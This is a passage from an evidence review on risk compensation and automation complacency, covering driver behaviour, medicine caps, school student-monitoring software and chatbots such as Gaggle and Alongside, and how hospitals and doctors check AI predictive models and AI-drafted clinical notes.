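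Formula One drivers seem to have offset safety improvements more fully. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of races from 1963 to 1973, estimated that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded most strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them. Racing drivers, though, can win prizes by taking risks, an incentive that commuters don't have.

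### Medicine bottles and a virtual roof

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Adults also found the caps awkward to open. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist Kip Viscusi found that the rule had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisonings. Poisonings from other painkillers had risen since 1972. Viscusi attributed the pattern to parents becoming less careful with medicines in general, including those the rule didn't cover. A follow-up, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, pointed to parents who left the caps off their bottles.

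The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, reached a much more positive conclusion. Its paper *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and prescription medicines has saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The estimate accounts for the general fall in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much medicine people bought. The commission was assessing safety rules of the kind it enforces, so it had a reason to find that they worked. But both results could be roughly right, because Viscusi counted poisonings and the commission counted deaths, and a child who takes longer to open a bottle may swallow fewer tablets.

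The spillover to other medicines is the most worrying finding for schools, because once a school buys safety software, staff might relax about things it can't detect, such as what pupils see on their own phones or write in notes passed in class. Pupils could then be less safe in those areas even if the software works perfectly on school laptops.

de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, tested risk compensation in simulated building work. Participants fixed shingles to a real roof section with a 27-degree slope while virtual reality made it seem 20 feet above the ground. They worked with three levels of protection, up to guardrails and a fall-arrest harness, in random order. With more protection they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer at risk. Their risk-taking rose by up to 55%.

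That number is the largest increase the researchers saw, not the average. The participants were students without roofing experience, and they knew they couldn't really fall 20 feet. The experiment measured how close people went to the edge, not how many would have been hurt, and a harness protects a roofer who goes too close. ISHN makes a similar point about American football, where players take more risks in full gear but suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

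### When people compensate

In 2000 the road-safety researcher James Hedlund argued, to make sense of the mixed results, that people take less care in response to a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it.

These conditions explain many of the differences between the studies. Drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes knew what the brakes could do and drove faster, while many drivers in Ohio probably didn't know they had them. Anyone who opens a medicine bottle notices the safety cap, and leaving it off saves trouble every time. Racing drivers have the strongest motive to take more risk and are free to act on it. A driver on a congested road may feel safer in a seat belt but can't go any faster.

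Compensation also depends on whether people chose the precaution. De la Garza and colleagues describe a study of pizza-delivery drivers at two stores. At one, the drivers helped to set a goal of stopping completely at 80% of junctions. At the other, managers imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but the drivers who had helped to set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Another study, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, found that people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors also kept further away from others. The mask study can't show that masks caused the caution, since careful people are more likely to do both. The pizza study is better evidence, and it suggests that teachers who help to choose a filter may use it more carefully than teachers who have one imposed on them.

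### Checking a machine that is usually right

Risk compensation can be a sensible choice, whereas automation complacency can develop without any decision. A driver who goes faster knowing the brakes are better, for example, has more or less decided how to use the extra safety.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe a closely related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system didn't alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. A counsellor who doesn't ask a withdrawn pupil how he is because his name isn't on the dashboard makes an error of omission, and one who calls the police about a short story that the software wrongly flagged as a threat makes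 an error of commission.

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to show how safety technology can affect individual users. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later a driver died in the first fatal American crash involving the system. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. NHTSA examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts, but drivers could also ignore some of the new safety features.

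People become more complacent about a tool as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a factory uses an AI tool to draft safety instructions for its machines, and 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous mistake. An engineer who reads them carefully catches 18, so 2 reach the workers. An update then cuts the mistakes to 5. The engineer now sees a bad draft about once in 200 instead of once in 50, and begins to skim. If she catches only 2 of the 5, then 3 reach the workers, who are less safe than before even though the tool makes a quarter as many mistakes. She would have to catch at least 60% of the mistakes to keep the workers as safe as they were.

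Recent experiments suggest that the engineer's employer could do something about this. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, reports on six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, in which Khanh Bao Quang Le and Werner Kunz studied how far employees neglect to check AI output that contains errors. The main cause was a lack of accountability, since people were much more likely to accept mistakes when it wasn't clear whose job it was to check. Complacency also increased when people had demanding work, juggled several tasks, or worked in teams where they could assume that a colleague would catch the mistake.

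This supports Sagan's worry about nuclear guards and Cheng's model of larger teams, in which people make less effort because others are watching too. Le and Kunz recommend giving one person responsibility for each check and telling people that they will have to explain what they reviewed and why they approved it. They also suggest rotating the job and reducing how many tasks people do at once. These measures are cheap compared with hiring another counsellor, but a school that gives all the checking to its busiest member of staff would not be following the advice on rotation and workload.

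Wright cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two in three respondents said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The survey can't show whether they would have checked a colleague's work more carefully.

### From drivers to school boards

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, so it applies most directly to individual staff in schools, clinics and offices. A teacher who has 30 pupils, a filter that someone else configured and colleagues who also receive the alerts is in a situation much like the one that made Le and Kunz's participants complacent. Teachers in that position very likely relax a little.

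School boards act through budgets and rules, and none of these studies tested budget decisions. Hedlund's conditions still give a rough idea of how a board might respond. A board will almost certainly notice a product it has paid for. The product gives board members less to worry about, and the price of a counsellor gives them a strong motive to cut back on counselling. They have less freedom to change their behaviour than drivers do, because staffing rules, union contracts and statutory guidance may restrict them. Where those limits are weak, a board could well be more prone to compensate than the drivers in Ohio were.

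The biggest difference between driving and a school's use of software is who gets hurt. The economist David Henderson, who writes for Econlib, once argued to Peltzman that faster driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. This is fair for a driver alone on the road, who gains the time and bears most of the extra risk. When a school uses software to save staff time, the school gains the time but its pupils bear the risk.

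In three of the findings, people were careless at someone else's expense. Parents left caps off bottles that their children could reach, and NASCAR drivers endangered pit crews. In the third, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance led to more road deaths, because insured drivers bear less of the cost of their accidents. An institution with a generous indemnity or legal immunity is in a similar position. The finding about parents is the hardest to reconcile with the view that goodwill solves the problem, because they surely cared more about their own children than a school board cares about any one pupil.

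Budgets also change in larger steps than driving does. A driver can go 2% faster, but a school with two counsellors can't easily cut its counselling by 2%. It may keep both for years after buying monitoring software, then leave a post vacant when one of them retires. Suppose 5 schools in a group of 100, with two counsellors each, do this. The group still has 195 of its 200 posts filled, a fall of 2.5% that researchers might dismiss as statistical noise, but those 5 schools have lost half their counselling. A study that reports only an average could therefore miss serious displacement, whereas an average is a reasonable summary when thousands of drivers each speed up slightly.

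Institutions have one advantage over drivers because they can make rules for their own staff and enforce them. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. The Army's training and procedures leaned towards trusting the machine, while the Navy's leaned towards trusting the human operator. Neither approach prevented every accident, and in one AEGIS case the harm came from a bias against the automation. But the comparison suggests that complacency depends partly on what an organisation tells its staff to do. A school, for example, can require someone to read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag, even if that person sees no need.

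An organisation can also make the opposite mistake, trusting the machine and punishing people who contradict it. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because of faults in an accounting system, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong. The system didn't use AI, and a researcher working on an ongoing study blamed the scandal on management, not technology. Managers had the authority to check the system but for years chose not to.

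Compensation can also change with time. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, everyone knew the roads were more dangerous, and Building Speed reports that insurance claims fell by 40%. Claims returned to normal after six weeks, and road deaths did so within two years. A school that has just bought monitoring software may be similarly careful at first, with staff answering every alert within the hour. Measurements from the first half-term would then overstate how careful the school will be a year later.

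## What schools have done with their own safeguards

Nobody appears to have compared the number of school counsellors, or the hours they spend with students, before and after monitoring software or an AI chatbot arrived. The evidence consists mostly of public records that reporters obtained, interviews with staff who answer alerts, and one small study of a chatbot's users. Where it shows the order of events, schools were usually short of staff before they bought the software.

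### The missing before-and-after study

In 2023 RAND researchers reviewed AI monitoring software for suicide risk and interviewed school staff, parents and advocates. According to K-12 Dive, they thought the software could be a useful part of suicide prevention, and they heard that it had found at-risk students whom other programmes would have missed. But they found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), describes limited understanding of how the programs work and how schools use them.

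Later work hasn't filled the gap. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, reported that no independent research shows that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. The evidence on chatbots is also thin. NPR's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (2026) calls the research on how AI can help students extremely limited, and Gaines (2026), in *Schools struggle to measure how much AI experiments are helping*, found that many schools running their own experiments can't easily tell whether AI helps or harms students.

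Some of the data exist but are hard to get. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that companies closely guard their false-alarm rates, so the public can see them only where schools keep their own records. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, sued a Texas district that refused to reveal which keywords and websites it monitors or blocks. The district argued that disclosure would expose its network to security threats.

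National figures offer a rough check on the view that monitoring software displaces counsellors. American schools have bought more of this software every year since 2013, according to O'Daffer and colleagues, and the number of counsellors has also risen in recent years. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, 88% of teachers said their school tracked students' online activity (*Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, The Pitch). If most of those schools had replaced counsellors with software, the national total would probably have fallen. But emergency pandemic funding, available for part of that time, could have hidden some displacement. The money has since run out, and Edutopia describes a single social worker covering more than 350 students.

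A better study could compare counsellor numbers in districts that bought the software early, bought it late, or bought it and then stopped. The purchasing database that O'Daffer and colleagues searched could show when each district first bought the software, and the US Department of Education publishes the number of counsellors in each district every year.

Researchers would need a few hundred districts to test whether monitoring software reduces counselling posts. If the software reduces posts by 2.5% on average, and changes in staffing typically differ between districts by about 10 percentage points for unrelated reasons, they would need about 250 districts with the software and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a 5% reduction, about 63 of each would be enough. Gaggle alone has about 1,500 client districts, so districts that use the software are easy to find,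 but districts that monitor nothing are becoming scarce.

Deaths are much harder to study because they are rare. If 10 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year and software prevented a fifth of those deaths, researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million students with the software and 3.5 million without it for a year to detect the difference. A single district would have too few students to show the effect in its statistics, even if the software had saved a life there.

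### Vancouver, Washington

Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle costs about as much as employing one extra counsellor. Between October 2023 and October 2024, the software raised alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of the district's enrolment and about 12 for every school day. One more counsellor couldn't have read 22,000 students' accounts or followed up a dozen new cases a day, but could have met 30 or 40 struggling students every fortnight for three years.

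Staff told Bryan and Lurye that the alerts had led them to students they would otherwise have missed. One counsellor received three or four a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases, often telling them something they didn't know. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at Skyview High School, said alerts let her meet students she might never have met. In the Highline district, near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been trafficked typed messages knowing that staff would read them. The former superintendent described this as the student's way of asking for help.

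These accounts support the addition view. Three or four alerts a month would not take a counsellor away from much other work, and there is no sign that Vancouver cut staff. But Bryan and Lurye give no staffing figures from before and after the purchase, so their report doesn't show whether the district was already short of counsellors or would have hired another if it hadn't bought Gaggle.

The district handled the alerts less well. Gaggle saved a screenshot of whatever triggered each alert, and anyone with the link could open it. When the reporters asked for records, officials sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents without realising that the links had no password. The documents showed that at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says the links have to work without one until then because emergency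 contacts often open them on their phones late at night. That is a fair reason, but the district still needed to know how the links worked before sharing them.

Monitoring can also weaken another safeguard, students' willingness to tell adults things. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a student named Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, even questions about her period. A school could keep every counsellor and still hear less from its students. The earlier research on drivers and parents has no close equivalent, because the people being protected there weren't hiding from the safety device.

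### What happened to the alerts

Bryan and Lurye obtained figures for Owasso, and Lurye for two other districts that use Gaggle.

| District | Period | Alerts | Outcome or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |

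Polk County's safety programme received a little over one alert a year for every 1,000 of its more than 100,000 students. In Vancouver, the software flagged about 100 students in every 1,000. The Polk figure comes from officers speaking at school board meetings and may include only the alerts that reached them.

About one Polk alert in seven led to a case under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. That is 18 children a year. If all of them were in serious danger and nobody else had noticed, the software did a lot of good. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic, not helpful. The figures don't show how many of the 72 needed one, or whether a counsellor spoke to them first. The adults did respond, which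 gives the addition view some support, but they may have used the most drastic measure available. The record also doesn't show how well staffed Polk's schools were before the software arrived.

In Lawrence, district staff checked the software's alerts, rejected most of them and changed the settings to reduce false alarms, more than 200 of which came from homework. Officials also say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If each alert took 20 minutes to check, 1,200 alerts would take 400 hours. About 270 of those hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, would go to non-issues instead of other duties.

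Checking an alert isn't always possible. Gaggle flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' accounts. Some students could show the alarm was false only because they had kept copies on their own devices.

The heaviest burden on record is in a Missouri school district. Talmage Clubbs, its director of counselling services, told The New York Times that alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and about a third of other counsellors', according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). This is the best evidence from any of these districts that alerts take time from other work, much as Chicago's police became slower to answer other calls when they were busy with gunshot alerts. However, some of the counsellors' time went to students in real danger whom they might otherwise not have seen.

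Clubbs also explained why a district might keep the software despite the cost. He said it is "hard to switch it off", even during the summer break, because somebody could die. A district that cancels its contract and then misses a suicidal student will be blamed for cancelling, while one that never bought the software can miss a student without anyone blaming a particular decision.

Owasso shows a different weakness, in how the district handled reports from families. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. Federal civil rights investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The district had used Gaggle since 2016, and the software sent it those 168 harassment alerts in the school year when Benedict died. This fits the displacement view,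 which predicts that a district receiving automatic alerts will neglect what families tell it directly. But the investigators didn't say that the software caused the neglect, and the district may have been just as indifferent before 2016.

In Tennessee, adults acted on a Gaggle alert without using much judgement. A 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people in an online chat with classmates, and police arrested her the same morning. She spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". Since 2023, however, state law has limited schools' discretion by requiring them to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The case is therefore poor evidence that software makes staff less thoughtful, but it does show that a vendor's intentions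 matter little once an alert reaches a school.

### Who answers at night

Software that runs around the clock requires someone to answer alerts at night, a job schools never had before. In January 2026, Gaggle announced AfterHours, a service in which its own team handles alerts at night, at weekends and during school holidays (Gaggle, 2026). When a student seems to be in immediate danger, the company's crisis counsellors contact a parent or guardian, and school staff hear about it on the next school day.

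Having the vendor's staff phone home relieves the school of a task that existed only because of the software, but the student loses the chance of a caller who knows the family. One gay teenager in Vancouver had written in an online diary about homophobic parents, and in Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. A school counsellor might know not to call such a home, but a stranger would know only if the district had recorded it. Gaggle says that its team follows protocols agreed with each district, so a careful district could try to pass on such warnings.

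Alongside works differently. It is a chatbot, represented by a cartoon llama called Kiwi, that teaches students aged about 9 to 18 to cope with everyday problems such as arguments with friends. More than 200 American schools use it, starting at about $10 per student a year. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, describe how the 2024 version handled danger:

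1. A safety system screened everything a student typed for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment.
2. If it detected a possible risk, the chatbot asked the student whether it had understood correctly.
3. If the student said yes, it asked questions from a standard scale for suicide risk, gave a 24-hour hotline number and helped the student write a safety plan. At the same time, the system sent a text message and an email to school staff.
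4. If the student said no, one of the company's clinicians reviewed the chat within 24 hours.

The third step leaves the school's own staff to respond at whatever hour the message arrives. *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (EdSurge, also published by the Guardian, March 2026) reports that Brittani Phillips, a middle school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, received a "severe" alert about an eighth grader at around 7 p.m. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother and called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and greets her in the hall.

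The fourth step is weaker. If a frightened student denies everything at 9 p.m., a human might not read the conversation until 9 p.m. the next day. Detection can also fail. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports that Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor who relied on the dashboard might have missed it. But when the system did recognise a crisis in the researchers' simulations, a real person called the guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

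TimelyCare, which now owns Alongside, lets each district decide whether students can use its service after school. A district that can't find anyone to answer a text at 7 p.m. could limit it to school hours. That would reduce the district's legal risk, but a student who wanted to talk in the evening would probably use a general chatbot, which wouldn't alert the school.

### Whether Alongside replaced anyone

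EdSurge reports that Putnam County was short of money and mental health staff when it adopted Alongside, which the district has now used for three years. Phillips supports about 360 middle schoolers. She says the chatbot deals with the "small fires", such as breakups, and leaves her more time for students close to a crisis. She also prefers it to the district's other monitoring tools, which steer students towards discipline.

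Phillips still does the work that needs judgement. By February she had received 19 severe alerts this school year from 393 active users, with some students causing more than one. Some boys type things like "my uncle touches me" to see whether anyone is listening. She takes them aside and watches how they react, in case it wasn't a joke. She says fewer boys try this each year, which she wouldn't know if she had stopped paying attention.

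So in Putnam County the tool filled a gap, and the counsellor used the time it saved on harder cases, as Gans and Goldfarb's model of automation would predict. The case is limited evidence, because Phillips is one conscientious counsellor who likes the product, and reporters are less likely to hear from a counsellor who has stopped opening the texts.

The chatbot could also displace care in a subtler way. Sarah Caliboso-Soto, a clinical social worker at the University of Southern California, told EdSurge that schools should watch whether students see clinically trained people less often once AI filters out the serious cases. A girl who would have come to the office about a breakup may now tell Kiwi instead. Phillips would save half an hour but lose a chance to notice that the girl has lost weight. The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage* (2025) raises a similar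 concern about California's college and career chatbots. Those chatbots also followed a counselor shortage, and the worry is that students who use them build fewer of the relationships that later lead to jobs.

Alongside doesn't seem to have replaced many conversations so far. TimelyCare's *K12 Annual Youth Wellness Report* (2026) counts 28,676 hours of student support. Spread over 200 schools, that is about 143 hours each, or less than four weeks of one full-time counsellor's work. The company also cites a study in which attendance improved by 20% among users, but gives no figures on staffing.

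The evidence on students' health gives schools no reason to try replacing staff with the app. Cohen and colleagues followed users at five schools in Texas and New Mexico in early 2024. Distress fell slightly after one month in a comparison of 43 students, but there was no statistically significant fall among 85 students at three months. Students who started with high distress improved at both points, but the app may not be the cause. People who fill in a questionnaire during a bad week tend to score better the next time anyway, and the study had no control group to measure this effect. The researchers' institutions included Northwestern University and Alongside, the app's maker.

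Common Sense Media tells schools not to use such apps as a substitute for adequate counselling staff, and to judge a product by what happens when a student discloses a crisis rather than by whether it is better than no support. That is a good test of safety, but it is less useful for deciding between the displacement and addition views, because in a school with one counsellor and hundreds of students, a student would often otherwise get no support.

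The same assessment covers Sonar, a service in which students text human "wellbeing coaches" and AI only suggests replies. Sonar's school partners report a 33% fall in referrals to clinicians, which is the closest thing to a measurement of displacement for any school product. The fall could mean that coaches helped students before their problems became serious, or that some students who needed a clinician stayed with a coach, who is trained but not licensed. A school could check by having a clinician review a sample of the students whom the coaches didn't refer.

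The coaches are themselves at risk of automation complacency. Common Sense Media warns that they may come to approve the AI's suggestions without thinking enough about them. A coach has about 15 active conversations an hour on average, or four minutes for each, and may have 30 or more at busy times, though not every conversation needs attention at once.

### Districts that took the decision back

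Some districts have limited or stopped using a product after looking at what it does. Durham piloted Gaggle in 2021, and most staff said in surveys that they found it helpful. A student then told a board meeting that a teacher had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, but Gaggle had alerted officials to what a classmate wrote. Nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the pilot. The board voted to stop using the software in 2023 because it didn't want to risk outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

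The board was protecting students' trust in their teachers, one of its own safeguards, from a vendor's safety feature. Its decision fits the view that the duty stays with the institution, since the board didn't treat the vendor's alerts or its own staff's approval as decisive. It is not known whether students were safer afterwards. Durham would be a good district for the missing study, which could test whether more students came forward in person after the monitoring ended.

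Lawrence made a smaller change. Its journalism students persuaded the district on free-speech grounds to exempt them from monitoring, Mollenkamp reports. In August 2025, a group of current and former students sued the district anyway, alleging unconstitutional surveillance.

The two largest American districts went further in September 2026, though their measures were aimed at chatbots and other classroom tools. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use themselves in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles followed within days with restrictions for students of all ages. Keierleber describes the pressure from parents that led up to this. One parent, Kelly Clancy, became alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that AI reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. She and other parents began campaigning for a moratorium last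 year.

These restrictions are the clearest sign that institutions haven't simply left safety to vendors. Los Angeles switched off Google's AI search features instead of relying on Google's safeguards. But the parents' complaints were largely about learning and overreliance on AI, so the restrictions don't show what schools think of filters and alerts. Thin staffing doesn't seem to have caused the restrictions either, though a ban does take fewer resources than supervision. A teacher who knows that the chatbots are off may pay less attention to what students do on their phones, where the ban has no effect, just as parents seem to have become less careful with uncapped medicines after safety caps were introduced on others.

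Monitoring software probably falls outside New York's moratorium, because students don't use it themselves. The moratorium also stops at the end of middle school, so eighth graders have lost tools that ninth graders can still use. The city could estimate whether the tools had been keeping students away from adults by comparing how often counsellors saw students in each grade last year and this year. It would have to allow for the move to high school, which changes how students seek help, and it would need last year's appointment records, which many schools may not have kept.

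## What clinics and employers have done with their own checks

Researchers have looked more closely at how people check AI in clinics and hiring than in schools. They have timed recruiters, counted the words doctors change in AI-written notes and asked more than 2,000 American hospitals whether they test the tools they buy. Most of these studies measure individuals, but a hospital can also weaken checks by no longer paying anyone to review notes. If doctors skim drafts, the hospital can notice and respond, for example by spot-checking notes or giving doctors more time. If the hospital itself has cut the review, noticing the problem falls to the same people who made that decision.

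### Whether hospitals test what they buy

A tool that works well in one hospital can work badly in another. Suppose a vendor's software flags 80% of the patients who are about to get worse and 10% of those who aren't. In a city hospital where 10% of patients get worse, nearly half of the alerts are correct. In a rural hospital where only 2% do, about one alert in seven is correct, even though the software performs as advertised. Nurses there would probably stop responding quickly, and managers would learn why only by testing the software on their own patients. Real tools can also miss a larger share of the patients who are getting worse when used in a new hospital. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* warns that performance depends heavily on the data a vendor used to train the model, and may be worse for some patients.

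Paige Nong and colleagues published a national survey of how hospitals test their predictive models in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, about 65% of American hospitals used these models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models.

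Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reports that hospitals were more likely to test models that predict risks to inpatients than models for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly think administrative tools are less risky. But choosing which outpatients need follow-up is more than an administrative task, since a patient the model misses may never get a call.

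*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares two years of the American Hospital Association's technology survey. The percentages below cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| What the hospital tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
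| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's 61% and 44% seem to match the stricter measure, so the gap between her 61% and the 82% doesn't show that testing soared. But hospitals did become more thorough, as the share of all hospitals that used predictive AI without testing most of it for accuracy fell from about 24% to about 21%, even though more hospitals were using it.

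In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy, and only about 3% knew that nobody had. 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested it for bias. These figures come from a survey sent to the person who knows most about each hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the doctors using the model probably don't either.

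Three-quarters of hospitals in the survey also said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. This could work as well in hospitals, but Le and Kunz's findings about unclear responsibility suggest that each group may assume another has done the test.

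These are the hospitals' own reports, and only about half of the hospitals surveyed replied. Still, they are evidence about organisations, and they show a safeguard growing, as the addition view predicts. They are much weaker evidence against displacement, because a hospital had no reason to test a predictive model before it had one. The safeguards a model could displace are older ones, such as a nurse's regular rounds, which Chang and colleagues don't report on.

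Generative AI has since spread faster than predictive AI did. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note. About a third had a chatbot for patients. Richwine and colleagues give no figures on testing for any of these tools.

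Checks may be weakest at small, remote hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that "critical access" hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are usually far from any other hospital, were less likely than others to test their predictive models. They were also slower to adopt those models, which limited the harm. Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference in how likely they were to use generative AI, after adjusting for features such as size and ownership. This suggests that critical access hospitals are no longer far behind in adopting AI, though they have less practice at testing it.

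### Doctors and the notes they sign

Doctors who use an AI scribe are supposed to read, correct and approve each draft. That review is the clinic's main safeguard against the software's mistakes, and doctors do it dozens of times a day, often between patients.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, recording each error and how much harm it could do if left uncorrected. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems. The most common fault was missing information, which affected 18% of drafts, and 11.5% contained something the software had made up. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that could have caused serious harm. One draft contained a false statement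 that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

The vendor could supply editing data for 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and doctors left 14.9% of notes exactly as the software wrote them. That 14.9% does not by itself show carelessness, because if two-thirds of drafts had nothing wrong with them, a careful doctor could have left far more unchanged. The differences between doctors are more worrying, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The first may have had simple appointments, liked the software's writing, or stopped reading closely.

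If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a potentially serious error. The study doesn't show how many of those errors the doctors corrected before signing. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in dentistry and medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A similar proportional reduction by the Davis doctors would have left about 50 notes in patients' records with a potentially serious error. This estimate is rough because speech recognition makes different mistakes from a scribe that summarises. According to the review, omissions may also be especially hard to catch, since the doctor has to notice something that isn't on the page.

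Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes seem to be checking the medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Forty per cent of the edits they coded involved tests, procedures or lab orders, and 27% involved medication. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Only about 7% of edits involved tone or how certain the note sounded. The study sampled only notes that clinicians had changed, so it doesn't show how many others went through unread.

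In an emergency department, doctors mostly added to the AI scribe's drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes with a median length of 168 words before editing. Doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. This fits the Davis finding that scribes mostly err by leaving things out, and it suggests that doctors notice many omissions even if those are hard to spot. But doctors may be slower to remove a false statement that reads well than to add a fact they remember.

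Checking can save time without becoming careless, but it is hard to tell from timings alone whether it has. In an orthopaedic office with 68 patients, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found that editing an AI draft took an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for writing a note unaided. Editing took 66 seconds in the morning and 45 in the afternoon, about a third less, while unaided writing got only 9% faster. The afternoon patients may have been simpler, or the drafts may have needed less work, but a tired doctor who trusts the software would produce the same pattern.

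All four studies are about individual clinicians, but the Davis pilot also offers evidence about organisations. The hospital asked each volunteer doctor to rate 20 drafts, which would have taken about 13 minutes at the median of 38 seconds per rating. Despite repeated reminders, most rated fewer than 20, and the median was 11. If a hospital relied on busy doctors to monitor its scribe without setting time aside, the monitoring would probably fade. Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals also watch the editing data, because a rise in unedited notes could show that doctors are becoming less vigilant. These data take almost no effort to collect, but a rise could also mean that the software has improved.

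### Colonoscopies without the AI

Some clinicians may get worse at a task after they start using AI for it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using such a tool for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

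The fall in detection doesn't look like chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period could have caused part of the drop. Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. His data can't confirm that explanation.

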